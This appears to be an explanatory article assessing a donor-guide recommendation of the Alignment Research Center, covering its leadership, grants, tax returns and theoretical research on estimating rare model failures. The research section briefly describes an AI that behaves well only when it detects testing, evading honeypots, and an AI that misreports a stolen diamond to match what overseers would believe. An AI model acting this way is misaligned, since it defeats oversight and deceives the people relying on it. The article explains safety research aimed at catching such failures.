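# Zvi Mowshowitz's recommendation to fund the Alignment Research Center's theory work

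## What did Mowshowitz recommend, and on what grounds?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a blog that follows artificial intelligence (AI) week by week. He also published two guides for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, which cover dozens of nonprofits, most of which work on the risks of advanced AI. In both, he recommended the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

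Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. Developers train modern systems largely by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and a system can learn to score well while aiming at something its developers did not want. Some researchers, including ARC's founder Paul Christiano, fear that a very capable system of this kind could permanently escape human control.

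### ARC from 2021 to 2026

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center*, on 27 April 2021, that he was now working full-time on a new nonprofit for "intent alignment" research.

ARC soon housed a second project, ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team has since left ARC and is now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *Paul Christiano* page describes METR as a project that ARC incubated and says that Christiano, a former adviser and board member, no longer has any tie to it. Mowshowitz lists METR separately, directly above ARC, and praises METR as the gold standard for outside testing of frontier models. Only the theory team remains at ARC, so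 a gift to ARC funds that team's work.

In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities relevant to national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jacob Hilton led ARC in his absence. Hilton had worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, and has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds, according to the *Jacob Hilton* profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A visitor who spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, even among AI safety groups.

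The newsletter *8/4* reported on 4 August 2026 that Christiano would return to the Alignment Research Center as executive director. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. The center now lists five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations. Christiano also sits on its three-person board, with Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin.

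A month later Christiano took on another role. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, he has a seat on the foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) had reported on 9 September 2026 that he was joining both boards. He also remains an adviser at CAISI, where he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the move neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. ARC's director therefore now has at least two other roles competing for his time, though both are at organizations that might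 use alignment research.

When the two guides came out, readers could not have known about the events of 2026. Hilton ran ARC at the time, and Christiano had, as far as a donor could tell, moved on to government work.

### The two entries

The entries are short enough to set side by side almost whole.

| | 2024 guide | 2025 guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | Theoretically motivated alignment work | Same |
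| Leader | Jacob Hilton | Same |
| Funding needed | High | Medium |
| Confidence level | High | High |
| Past work | A "long track record of good work" | Same |
| Christiano | "remains excited" | "remained excited as of 2024" |
| Verdict | A "safe bet" for donors with no particular person or small group in mind | Same |
| How to give | No details | Donation link and Hilton's email address |

The 2024 entry has two sentences, about fifty words in all, below the rating lines. For 2025, Mowshowitz changed the tense of one verb and added a date and contact details. He names no paper, theorem or method in either year, and he does not mention heuristic arguments, the reasoned estimates short of proof around which ARC has built its research. He credits ARC with a track record but does not explain which work he means or whether he counts the evaluations work that left with METR, so the entries give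 a donor no starting point for checking the claim.

In the 2025 guide, Mowshowitz wrote that he was giving his full opinion of every organisation he listed, so the brevity of this entry does not imply a longer private verdict. He also wrote that he silently left out any organisation that his full opinion would not help. A listing is therefore some evidence of his approval, but the lack of criticism in it adds little, because he would have left out the organisations he judged most harshly.

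Only ARC's "funding needed" rating changed, from high to medium. This rating is Mowshowitz's rough estimate of how much more money an organisation could use. Low means that less than about $250,000 would probably fund it fully, medium that somewhere between that and $2 million would, and high that it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He gave no reason for lowering ARC's rating, and the general trend was upward. He remarked in 2025 that many more organisations now belonged in the high band and that he had decided not to change the thresholds. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also went from high to medium. The change doesn't reflect how good he thought ARC was, and it matters mainly to donors with several million dollars to give.

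A "confidence level" of high means that Mowshowitz had enough information to be sure an organisation was at least a good pick. He declined to rank organisations more finely than high, medium and low. Among the groups he classed as doing machine learning alignment research, six of eleven received a high rating in 2024 and seven of ten in 2025. He never singled out ARC. His favourite in 2025, across every category, was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue.

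Mowshowitz's high confidence grade does not imply that he expected success, since he gave the same grade to the Topos Institute, which does mathematics for AI alignment, while writing that its work probably amounts to nothing and that the upside justifies the attempt. He attached no such warning to ARC, although its work is also mathematical and speculative. His "safe bet" is best read as a judgement that capable researchers will spend a donation on serious work and that the money will help attract more of them. He did not address whether the research is likely to succeed.

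### How he reached the ratings

Mowshowitz learned much of what he knew about the organisations in his guides through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. SFF invites a panel of "recommenders" to evaluate applicants, and Mowshowitz served as one in 2021, 2024 and 2025. He described the 2024 round in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024).

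Applicants first had to win at least $10,000 from a separate group of "speculation granters", unless a recommender asked to see their application. Twelve recommenders then studied the applications, held three or four meetings of three hours each, and estimated the value of an additional dollar to each organisation at different levels of funding. Tallinn and the other funders decided how much money each recommender controlled. A computer program then cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the organisation that recommender valued most at that point, until the money ran out. Under these rules, an applicant does better if one recommender strongly supports it than if all of them mildly approve.

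Mowshowitz had well over a hundred applications to judge, and roughly $1 million depended on his decisions. He compared the work to blitz chess. He read most applications once, glanced at selected links, and gave them a middling score. For some, he emailed contacts or arranged a call. Even the applications he studied most usually got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and rarely more than that off the phone. He was on a three-person "freedom" track, separate from the main panel, so he could compare notes with only two colleagues.

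It is unclear how much of this attention went to ARC. Mowshowitz does not say whether ARC applied in either round, and the 2025 guide includes organisations that applied in neither. He wrote that he "didn't investigate too deeply" in alignment research in 2024 beyond what he already knew, because his SFF budget was limited and he thought direct research support was a lower priority. He gave it lower priority partly because it was already "legible", his word for work whose value outsiders and large funders can easily see. He repeated this statement in the 2025 guide, specifying that it applied to 2024, and reported no new investigation of the category as a whole. He added that employees of AI companies were especially well placed to judge such groups because of their technical knowledge and contacts.

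Mowshowitz may already have known a good deal about ARC. He has followed the field for years, and he told readers to assume that an organisation had received too little scrutiny unless he knew it from elsewhere. ARC may well be one of those exceptions. But he did not say what he knew, so readers have to take it on trust.

When time was short, Mowshowitz relied on "a single, very hard to fake signal". It could be someone he trusted, either working on the project or vouching for it, or a large accomplishment or excellent piece of work that he could verify, often personally. In ARC's entry, Christiano is the trusted person and the track record is the accomplishment.

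### How much is Christiano's word worth?

Few people were better placed than Christiano to judge ARC's research. He started it, he understood the mathematics, and by 2024 he no longer ran the organisation, so his job did not depend on its success. A donor would have wanted to know if he had lost confidence in the work.

Founders usually remain enthusiastic about what they founded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 in 100 founders of good research groups are still keen after three years, and so are 80 in 100 founders of mediocre ones. A donor who starts out 50% confident that ARC is good should move to about 54% on learning that its founder is still keen, or to 20% on learning that he no longer is. Checking the founder's enthusiasm can therefore help a donor avoid a disastrous grant, but it does little to separate a good group from an ordinary one. Christiano's technical reputation gives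 his opinion more weight than the average founder's, but he still isn't independent.

Mowshowitz had better evidence for some other groups in the guide than for ARC. For Timaeus, an interpretability group, he cited high praise from the researchers Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, along with signs that it had influenced research plans at top AI companies. In 2025 he wrote that he had confirmed all this again. In 2024 he gave FAR AI, another alignment group, only medium confidence, with the caveat that his verification was second-hand. The only source he named for ARC was also second-hand, and an insider, yet he gave ARC a high rating. ARC's track record may explain the difference, but the entry is too brief to tell.

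In the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz explained that if he had last investigated an organisation in 2024 and heard nothing since, his confidence in it would be somewhat lower simply because his information was old. He corrected "remains excited" to "remained excited as of 2024", which suggests that he had not asked Christiano again. He still listed his confidence in ARC as high, but a three-step scale could hide a small drop, and his ratings did not always match his text. He wrote that he had lowered the Existential Risk Observatory to low confidence, for example, but its listed rating was still medium. ARC's unchanged rating is therefore weak evidence of fresh approval.

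Mowshowitz raised the question of whether relying on trusted people creates a problem of insiders versus outsiders. He answered "Oh, hell yes", and wrote that he had tried to correct for it but probably not enough. ARC is about as much of an insider as an alignment group can be. An unknown team of equal merit, without Christiano to vouch for it, could easily have ended up in the middle of his list. This is a reason to doubt that ARC was better than the groups he left out, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it was a good pick, which is all he claimed in his rating.

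### A safe default in a guide that favours the obscure

The guides' general advice partly helps ARC's case and partly weakens it. Mowshowitz urges donors to practise "retrospective funding", which means giving people who have done exceptional work more freedom later than their next project alone would justify, and no longer making them prove their worth every year. This is sensible for theoretical research, where years can pass between results, and it makes a long track record a substantial argument for funding. But donors must first identify the exceptional past work, and the entries don't do this for them.

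He also warns against thinking only about what one more dollar will do. He argues that funders who pay only when a project is in danger teach organisations to put their best work at risk, and penalise those that keep their costs low. In 2025 he described donors who always insist on being the funder of last resort as defectors. By this reasoning, a donor need not refuse to fund ARC just because someone else might have done so.

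Elsewhere in the same guides, though, he asks who else might fund a cause. He writes that the best places to give are those where a donor has "local knowledge" of people doing good work that others overlook. If a cause is clear to the donor, the donor should be keener to fund it the less legible it is to everyone else. Obvious opportunities tend to attract money already, and there may be a reason why some haven't, a problem economists call adverse selection. By contrast, he presents ARC as a reputable organisation in a field he considered legible, and recommends it to people who have no local knowledge at all.

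On this reading, Mowshowitz advises donors who know a promising researcher to fund that researcher, and offers ARC as a fallback for those who want to support alignment research but have no better lead. The two pieces of advice are then consistent, because the entry recommends ARC only to donors with no particular person or small group in mind.

The word "legible" fits ARC awkwardly, because outsiders can easily see its reputation but would struggle to assess its research without specialist knowledge. In his account of the SFF round, Mowshowitz complained that it was difficult to get people to back "a bunch of abstract math on the chance it is world changing", and in both guides he put a high value on technical approaches outside the mainstream. He could have recommended ARC on those grounds, as a long shot that ordinary funders undervalue. That argument would have been more interesting than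 the one he made, and it would have required an account of the research.

Mowshowitz told readers planning a gift that was large for them to do research in proportion to its size, and in 2025 he suggested comparing notes with people they trust. He told small donors to investigate less if the duty to investigate would stop them from giving at all. His two sentences on ARC may therefore be enough for a gift of a few hundred dollars, but for a few hundred thousand they are a reason to start asking questions, beginning with what ARC has found out.

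### Since the 2025 guide

The guide has no 2026 edition, so its ARC entry still dates from 2025. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, is a fundraising letter for Balsa, the policy nonprofit that Mowshowitz founded. In it, he wrote that he had not had time to renew the guide and would instead offer a shorter update on his top picks, with a focus on a project called Lightcone Commons.

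Mowshowitz has followed Christiano closely in the meantime. In *AI #195* (2026), on 19 November, he announced a full post on Christiano's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Christiano warned of how fast AI might accelerate. A week later, in *AI #196* (2026), he was still recommending the interview, and gave thanks that people now trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money". These remarks do not assess the research of Christiano's organisation, so they do not update the rating.

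The rating would benefit from an update. When the leader of another group, Safer AI, stepped down in 2025, Mowshowitz cut the group's confidence level to low and wrote that it would need a new evaluation before any substantial donation. ARC has also changed leaders since his last entry. Its new leader, Christiano, is the person whose enthusiasm supported the recommendation, which most donors would count as good news. His decision to come back and run ARC is also stronger evidence than his excitement was, because he gave up other uses of his time to do it. But as ARC's executive director, he now has a stake in the answer when donors ask him whether it deserves money.

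## Who has funded ARC, and could it use more money?

Donors who ask Christiano that question can check part of his answer themselves, because some of ARC's funders publish their grants and US charities must make their tax returns public.

### The known grants

ARC took in less than half a million dollars in 2021, its first year. The larger grants began in 2022. Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made two that year. Jaan Tallinn made a bigger one on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His next grant, in 2023, went to the evaluations team that later became METR. According to the nonprofit database Cause IQ, a grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also went to that team.

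| When | Funder | Amount | For |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 (returned) | ARC |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | ARC |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | ARC |
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | ARC |
| First half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $3,247,000 | Evaluations team |
| No date listed | Founders Pledge | $1,846,000 | Evaluations team |
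| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $197,000 | ARC |

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on the same risks, also gave ARC a little money. That is probably why Cause IQ lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA, then the fund's parent charity, among ARC's donors.

Without the FTX money, the grants in the table total about $9.0 million, of which $5.1 million was for evaluations. The only grant in the table since 2022 that the theory team could have used is the one for $197,000. ARC received $20.2 million in contributions from 2021 to 2024, according to the copy of its 2024 tax return at Siviq, another nonprofit database. More than half of that therefore came from donors who are not in the table, and the public copies of the returns leave out donors' names.

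Some of these funders were close to ARC. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, sat on ARC's board until April 2023. Open Philanthropy's support therefore shows that well-informed people liked ARC, but it isn't an independent judgment.

### The FTX grant

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums for work on AI risk. It went bankrupt in November 2022, when it could not repay its customers' deposits. Its foundation had given ARC $1.25 million earlier that year. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return the money because it now believed it belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors.

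ARC did not yet know how to return its FTX grant responsibly while the bankruptcy was unresolved, so it set the money aside. It said it might change its mind if customers and creditors unexpectedly got everything back. ARC found the decision easy because it had not spent most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their FTX grants and had worse prospects of raising more money.

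One of those supporters was probably Open Philanthropy, which made its second grant, for exactly the same amount, in the month of the collapse. Open Philanthropy lists the grant only as general support, so the match could be a coincidence.

ARC wrote in a 2024 update to its statement that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. It may have done so in 2023, because its tax return for that year, also at Siviq, shows a liability of exactly $1.25 million at the start of the year and none at the end. ARC had recorded the grant as a debt, so repaying it did not count as an expense.

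The remark about other supporters is the most useful detail here for a donor today, because it shows that ARC expected no trouble replacing the money it gave up in late 2022. That sum was almost as large as the $1.43 million ARC spent that year.

### What SFF's recommenders did with ARC in 2024

ARC applied to SFF in 2024 and received $197,000. More than thirty organisations received more that year. Tallinn's 2022 grant to ARC, the largest in its round, was eleven times the size of the 2024 grant.

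The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* attributes $142,000 of the sum to the main panel, $16,000 to the "freedom" track, and most of the rest to an artificial recommender that averaged the human ones. The total includes $50,000 that ARC had already received as a speculation grant.

Mowshowitz served on the freedom track with two colleagues. In the same year that he called ARC a safe bet, the three of them directed roughly $3.4 million, of which $16,000 went to ARC and $213,000 to the Topos Institute, which he also rated highly.

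The lower priority he put on direct research support in that round partly explains this apparent contradiction. The freedom track also had less reason to support ARC once the main panel had backed it. Still, this suggests that he thought well of ARC but didn't think it urgently needed money, which doesn't fit well with the "high" funding need he gave it in that year's guide.

The other recommenders seem to have felt the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* advised donors on how to divide any further money. ARC would get nothing from an extra $5 million and $110,000 from an extra $10 million.

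The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to METR in 2025 and 2026, but none to ARC in either year. It lists only successful applicants, so ARC may have applied and been rejected or, more likely given its earlier success, not applied.

### The tax returns

ARC's tax returns show more of its finances than the grants do. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Siviq's copies of the returns. Grantable, a site for people seeking grants, lists the same revenue and expenses for 2021, 2023 and 2024.

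| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Theory programme | Evaluations programme | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 0.48 | 0.15 | n/a | n/a | 0.32 |
| 2022 | 4.47 | 1.43 | n/a | n/a | 3.36 |
| 2023 | 10.04 | 6.27 | 0.94 | 4.16 | 7.13 |
| 2024 | 5.22 | 9.05 | 1.88 | 6.64 | 3.30 |

The two programme columns do not add up to total expenses because they exclude management and fundraising costs. Neither database has a return for 2025 yet, and charities can file as late as mid-November of the following year.

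The theory team had much less money than you would think from ARC's totals. In 2023, ARC took in $10 million and spent more than four times as much on evaluations as on theory. The theory programme has always been small, though it doubled in 2024, when ARC hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors.

### How long would the reserves have lasted?

At the end of 2024, ARC had net assets of $3.30 million. Its expenses that year were $9.05 million, but half of that was a one-time grant of $4.55 million to METR, which ARC made when its evaluations team became a separate charity in May 2024. Dividing net assets by total expenses would therefore badly underestimate how long ARC's money would last, at about four months.

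Without that grant, expenses were $4.50 million, and the reserves would have covered just under nine months. This is still too pessimistic, because ARC kept paying for evaluations until the split, and these cost it $2.09 million in 2024 on top of the grant. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's own 2024 return, lists several METR staff who were also paid by a related organisation that year. One of them, Kyle Scott, received $94,127 from it, exactly what ARC reported paying him.

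That leaves $2.41 million for the theory programme and all of ARC's overheads. The reserves would have lasted a little over 16 months at this rate, and 21 months if they had covered only the theory programme's direct costs of $1.88 million. The 16-month estimate is safer for planning, although evaluations must have accounted for some of the overheads. The FTX repayment does not change either estimate, because it was not among the year's expenses.

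About $490,000 of the reserves was money that METR still owed ARC. ARC also used donated services and facilities worth $455,000, which it would have had to pay for if the donors had stopped.

With 16 months of reserves, ARC is comfortable but not rich, which fits the "medium" rating in Mowshowitz's 2025 guide better than the "high" of 2024. The $2 million threshold for "high" was close to a year's costs for the theory team, so ARC could have used that much only by growing quickly or saving for later years, which are both reasonable plans but not urgent ones.

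These figures are now almost two years old. If ARC had raised nothing after 2024 and kept spending at the same rate, it would have run out of money in about May 2026. It was hiring three months later, so somebody has almost certainly given it money since 2024, and enough for Christiano to plan an expansion.

### Is ARC short of money or of people?

When Christiano returned in August 2026, he expected ARC to grow rapidly within months. He was looking for a chief of staff and for an engineer to automate more of ARC's research with AI, and planned to hire more researchers soon afterwards. He thought that the AI safety community undervalued this kind of work, and urged people who cared about the problem to consider joining. He did not ask them to donate, and mentioned funding only as one of the miscellaneous jobs that the chief of staff would take over from him.

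A director worried about money would probably have asked for some. ARC's staffing also suggests that suitable people were harder to find than funds. Its 2024 return lists five theory researchers among its best-paid employees: Hilton, Lecomte, Eric Neyman, David Matolcsi and Mark Xu. The last three are no longer on its staff list. ARC has since added Christiano, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer, so it again has five researchers. It ended up no bigger even though it had money in the bank throughout.

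The two shortages are partly linked, since a richer organisation can offer better pay. In 2024 ARC paid these five between $137,000 and $328,000, far less than the leading AI companies offer their best researchers. But ARC sets salaries within bands based on a survey of comparable organisations, and it did not give Hilton a raise when he became its director. More donations would help it compete for staff only if it changed that policy.

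At those salaries, a gift of $250,000 pays for about one researcher for a year. If ARC doubled its team to ten and its costs doubled too, it would need roughly another $2.4 million a year, which would put it back in Mowshowitz's "high" band. ARC has not published a budget for its expansion, so any estimate of its current funding gap is a guess. The gap could be zero if donors have already promised the money, or several million dollars if they have not.

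If AI systems take over much of ARC's technical work, computing could become a major cost, and ARC could then use donations to do more research without first finding another mathematician. In 2024 it spent only $111,000 on information technology, including whatever the evaluations team used before it left. The engineer's duties include securing access to models and computing power, so Christiano evidently expects to need more of both. AI companies might supply them free or at a discount.

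### Would someone else pay anyway?

Alignment research has far more money available than when Mowshowitz wrote his guides. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round for 2026, but now puts the total at $63.64 million, with Moskovitz joining Tallinn as a funder. Large donors are evidently willing to fund theory, since some of the money went to groups whose work is about as abstract as ARC's, including $1.02 million to Dovetail, which studies the mathematics of agents.

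Staff at AI companies are another likely source of funding. Many hold shares that have risen enormously in value, and some plan to give much of that wealth away. ARC would be an easy choice for them, because Christiano and Hilton both used to work at OpenAI and technical donors can judge the research themselves. It is not public whether ARC has received any of this money. The OpenAI Foundation is another large potential source, but a grant from it would be awkward because Christiano sits on its board and runs ARC.

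ARC may still not get the money it needs. Wealthy donors can each assume that someone else has fully funded a well-known group, and Christiano's other roles leave him limited time to correct them. ARC's known support has come from very few people, so losing one donor could hurt it. A promise of several years' funding would be worth more to ARC than its face value, because ARC could then offer researchers secure jobs on a project that may take years to produce results.

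A small gift does less. If ARC has a budget in mind and larger donors will cover the rest, as they were ready to do in 2022, then $1,000 from a member of the public mostly saves one of those donors $1,000. That donor will probably give the money to another group working on AI risk, so the gift still does some good, but its value depends more on which group that donor picks than on ARC's research.

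## What is ARC's research trying to do, and what has it achieved?

ARC's theory team works on the problem that testing can miss rare failures. Suppose an AI model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. If it answers a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day. A developer who tests it on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

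A deceptive model would be even harder to catch, because if it can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in every test, and more testing won't help. AIcrowd, a company that ran a contest with ARC in 2026, gives this as a motive for the work, saying that a capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", or staged opportunities to misbehave.

ARC therefore wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often it would fail. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network does. The developer has all of them, but a large model has billions, and nobody knows how to work out a failure rate from them.

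### From a guarded diamond to heuristic arguments

ARC's first major report, in December 2021, was about "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows. It used the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know this, but if people train it on their own judgements of the video, it may learn to tell them what they would believe from watching it.

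One possible answer is to work out why the video normally shows a diamond, which is that the diamond is there. If the video ever looks fine for some other reason, an alarm should go off, even if nobody can see anything wrong. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A mathematical proof would be too strict a requirement, because networks are too messy to prove much about.

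Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker standard in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone notices a reason why two of them are linked, and the estimate then changes to reflect the link. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong, but it still gives a number. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton's 2024 overview, described the idea as a way to point at part of a system and say "we are treating this as noise".

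The other intended use is to estimate the probability of rare outputs. In 2024, Wilson Wu and Hilton tested two ways to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular unlikely word. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and uses the tail to estimate the probability. Both methods beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did better of the two, but activation extrapolation is closer to what ARC has done since.

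### A worked example

Suppose one unit of a neural network has two inputs, x and y, and outputs max(0, 3x + 4y). If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then 3x + 4y is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing its negative values with zero gives a mean output of 5/√(2π), or about 1.995.

That took one formula. The output has a variance of about 8.52, so getting the same answer by sampling, with a standard error of 0.01, would take 8.52/0.01², or about 85,000 runs.

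We now add a second unit, max(0, 4x + 3y), and a unit in the next layer that outputs the first minus the second, or zero if that is negative. The two first-layer units have the same mean and variance. If we assume they are independent and their difference is normal, the same method gives the new unit a mean of 1.65. This is far too high, because the two units share their inputs and mostly rise and fall together, so their difference is usually small. When we include their covariance, the estimate falls to 0.39.

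The true mean is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. Including the covariance removed most of the error, but the difference between the units is not normal either, because it is exactly zero when both are off, about 45% of the time. To do better, we would have to track the shape of the distribution as well.

This soon requires a lot of computation. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs of different units and about 2.8 million triples, and any links the estimate leaves out in one layer can distort it in the next.

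### The matching sampling principle

Before 2025 ARC had no clear standard for when such an estimate was good enough. Neyman and colleagues then proposed that it should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. This standard is hard to meet because sampling works on any network, however complex, and its expected squared error after N runs is the variance of the output divided by N.

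The estimate must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not managed to define formally. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer gave the usual informal version, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

His example concerns whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1, a sampler adds up the scores to get 40, divides by 1,000 and answers 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that has no reason to expect either score divides the same 40 by 2³⁰ and answers almost exactly zero, because the numbers it checked are no evidence about the rest. If the true average were 0.04, there would have to be a reason, which someone would have to give the estimator.

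The average-case version of the matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks with that architecture. Trained networks aren't random, so ARC also conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that an estimator can use to match sampling on that network.

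As stated, this has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by asking about many averages at once. The network gets an extra input, called the context, which is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed, and the estimator must do well on a typical context. If there are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each, it has to describe how the network works.

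An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also conjectures that an algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. That would roughly double the compute needed, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC's goal is to catch failures that sampling misses, but it aims only to match sampling for now. It reasons that an estimator that matches sampling on networks with no patterns to exploit should do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have many. This hope is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

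### Results on random problems

Most of ARC's successes concern formulas or untrained networks with random parameters. ARC regards these as the base case because a trained network starts out random and probably keeps much of that randomness.

ARC's 2025 work began with a geometric puzzle. Many random planes cut a sphere through its centre, and one side of each plane is chosen. The task is to estimate what fraction of the sphere's surface lies on the chosen side of every plane. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and simplifies its description of the remaining region after each step to keep it from getting too large. The same approach works for other averages of random products, such as the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. It roughly matches or beats sampling on these problems, but has fallen further behind on one kind of matrix permanent, a sum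 over all ways of picking one entry from each row and column.

ARC also hoped for a stronger result, conjecturing that a mechanistic estimator could always keep its total squared error finite when added up over longer and longer runs. Sampling's total is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so this would amount to a logarithmic speedup. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture holds for random logical formulas and two other problems but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof, as part of a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The result doesn't refute ARC's original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling.

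The most important result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such a network, given its random weights, without running any inputs through it. Their method, cumulant propagation, is a systematic version of the worked example. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail, starting with the mean, then the variances and covariances, then higher-order terms that are all zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to some maximum order, and takes the final layer's mean as its estimate.

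They proved that for a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm matches sampling as the width n grows, and that a refined version needs about n times less computing. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the refined version has this advantage only when the required squared error is on the order of 1/n² or less.

The experiments used networks 256 units wide, with the same max(0, z) function as in the worked example. Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, they were less efficient than sampling at the highest order tested. The current code compares less well with sampling on running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

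They also tested the algorithm on rare events by estimating how often a network's final value would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling on that budget would almost always produce no such events, and so an estimate of zero. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about one in 50 million. This is the best evidence yet that ARC's approach can work as intended, although the "failures" were defined by an arbitrary threshold and the networks were untrained. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the research, so ARC has had at least one government funder since the period covered by its tax returns.

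### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. Contestants received the weights of random networks and a fixed computing budget, and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling, and any help from AI. ARC expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic.

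A warm-up round used networks with eight layers, and the leading entries seem to have combined ARC's cumulant method with small trained networks. For Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, ARC raised the depth to 32 layers. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance.

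The contestant jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help summarise the entrants' write-ups in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. According to the census, Team Puffi cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but the error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling method that spreads its inputs in a carefully chosen pattern. It isn't clear that both methods used the same amount of computing. The team scored much better with a hybrid method that used an analysis of the first nine layers to correct the samples, which reduced their error by a further 18%.

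Phase 2, which offered another $100,000 in prizes, closed on 17 October. The organisers were due to name the winners on 15 November, but neither phase's results appear to be public.

Depth may be less of an obstacle than the loss at 32 layers in Phase 1 suggests. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1 to 8 in Phase 1 and 1 to 64 in Phase 2. The four-layer networks on which ARC had comfortably beaten sampling also had a ratio of 1 to 64, so the Phase 2 results will be a fairer test of the method. Large language models are also much wider than they are deep. GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128. But GPT-3 is a trained transformer, a more complicated design, and none of ARC's theorems apply to it.

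### Results on trained networks

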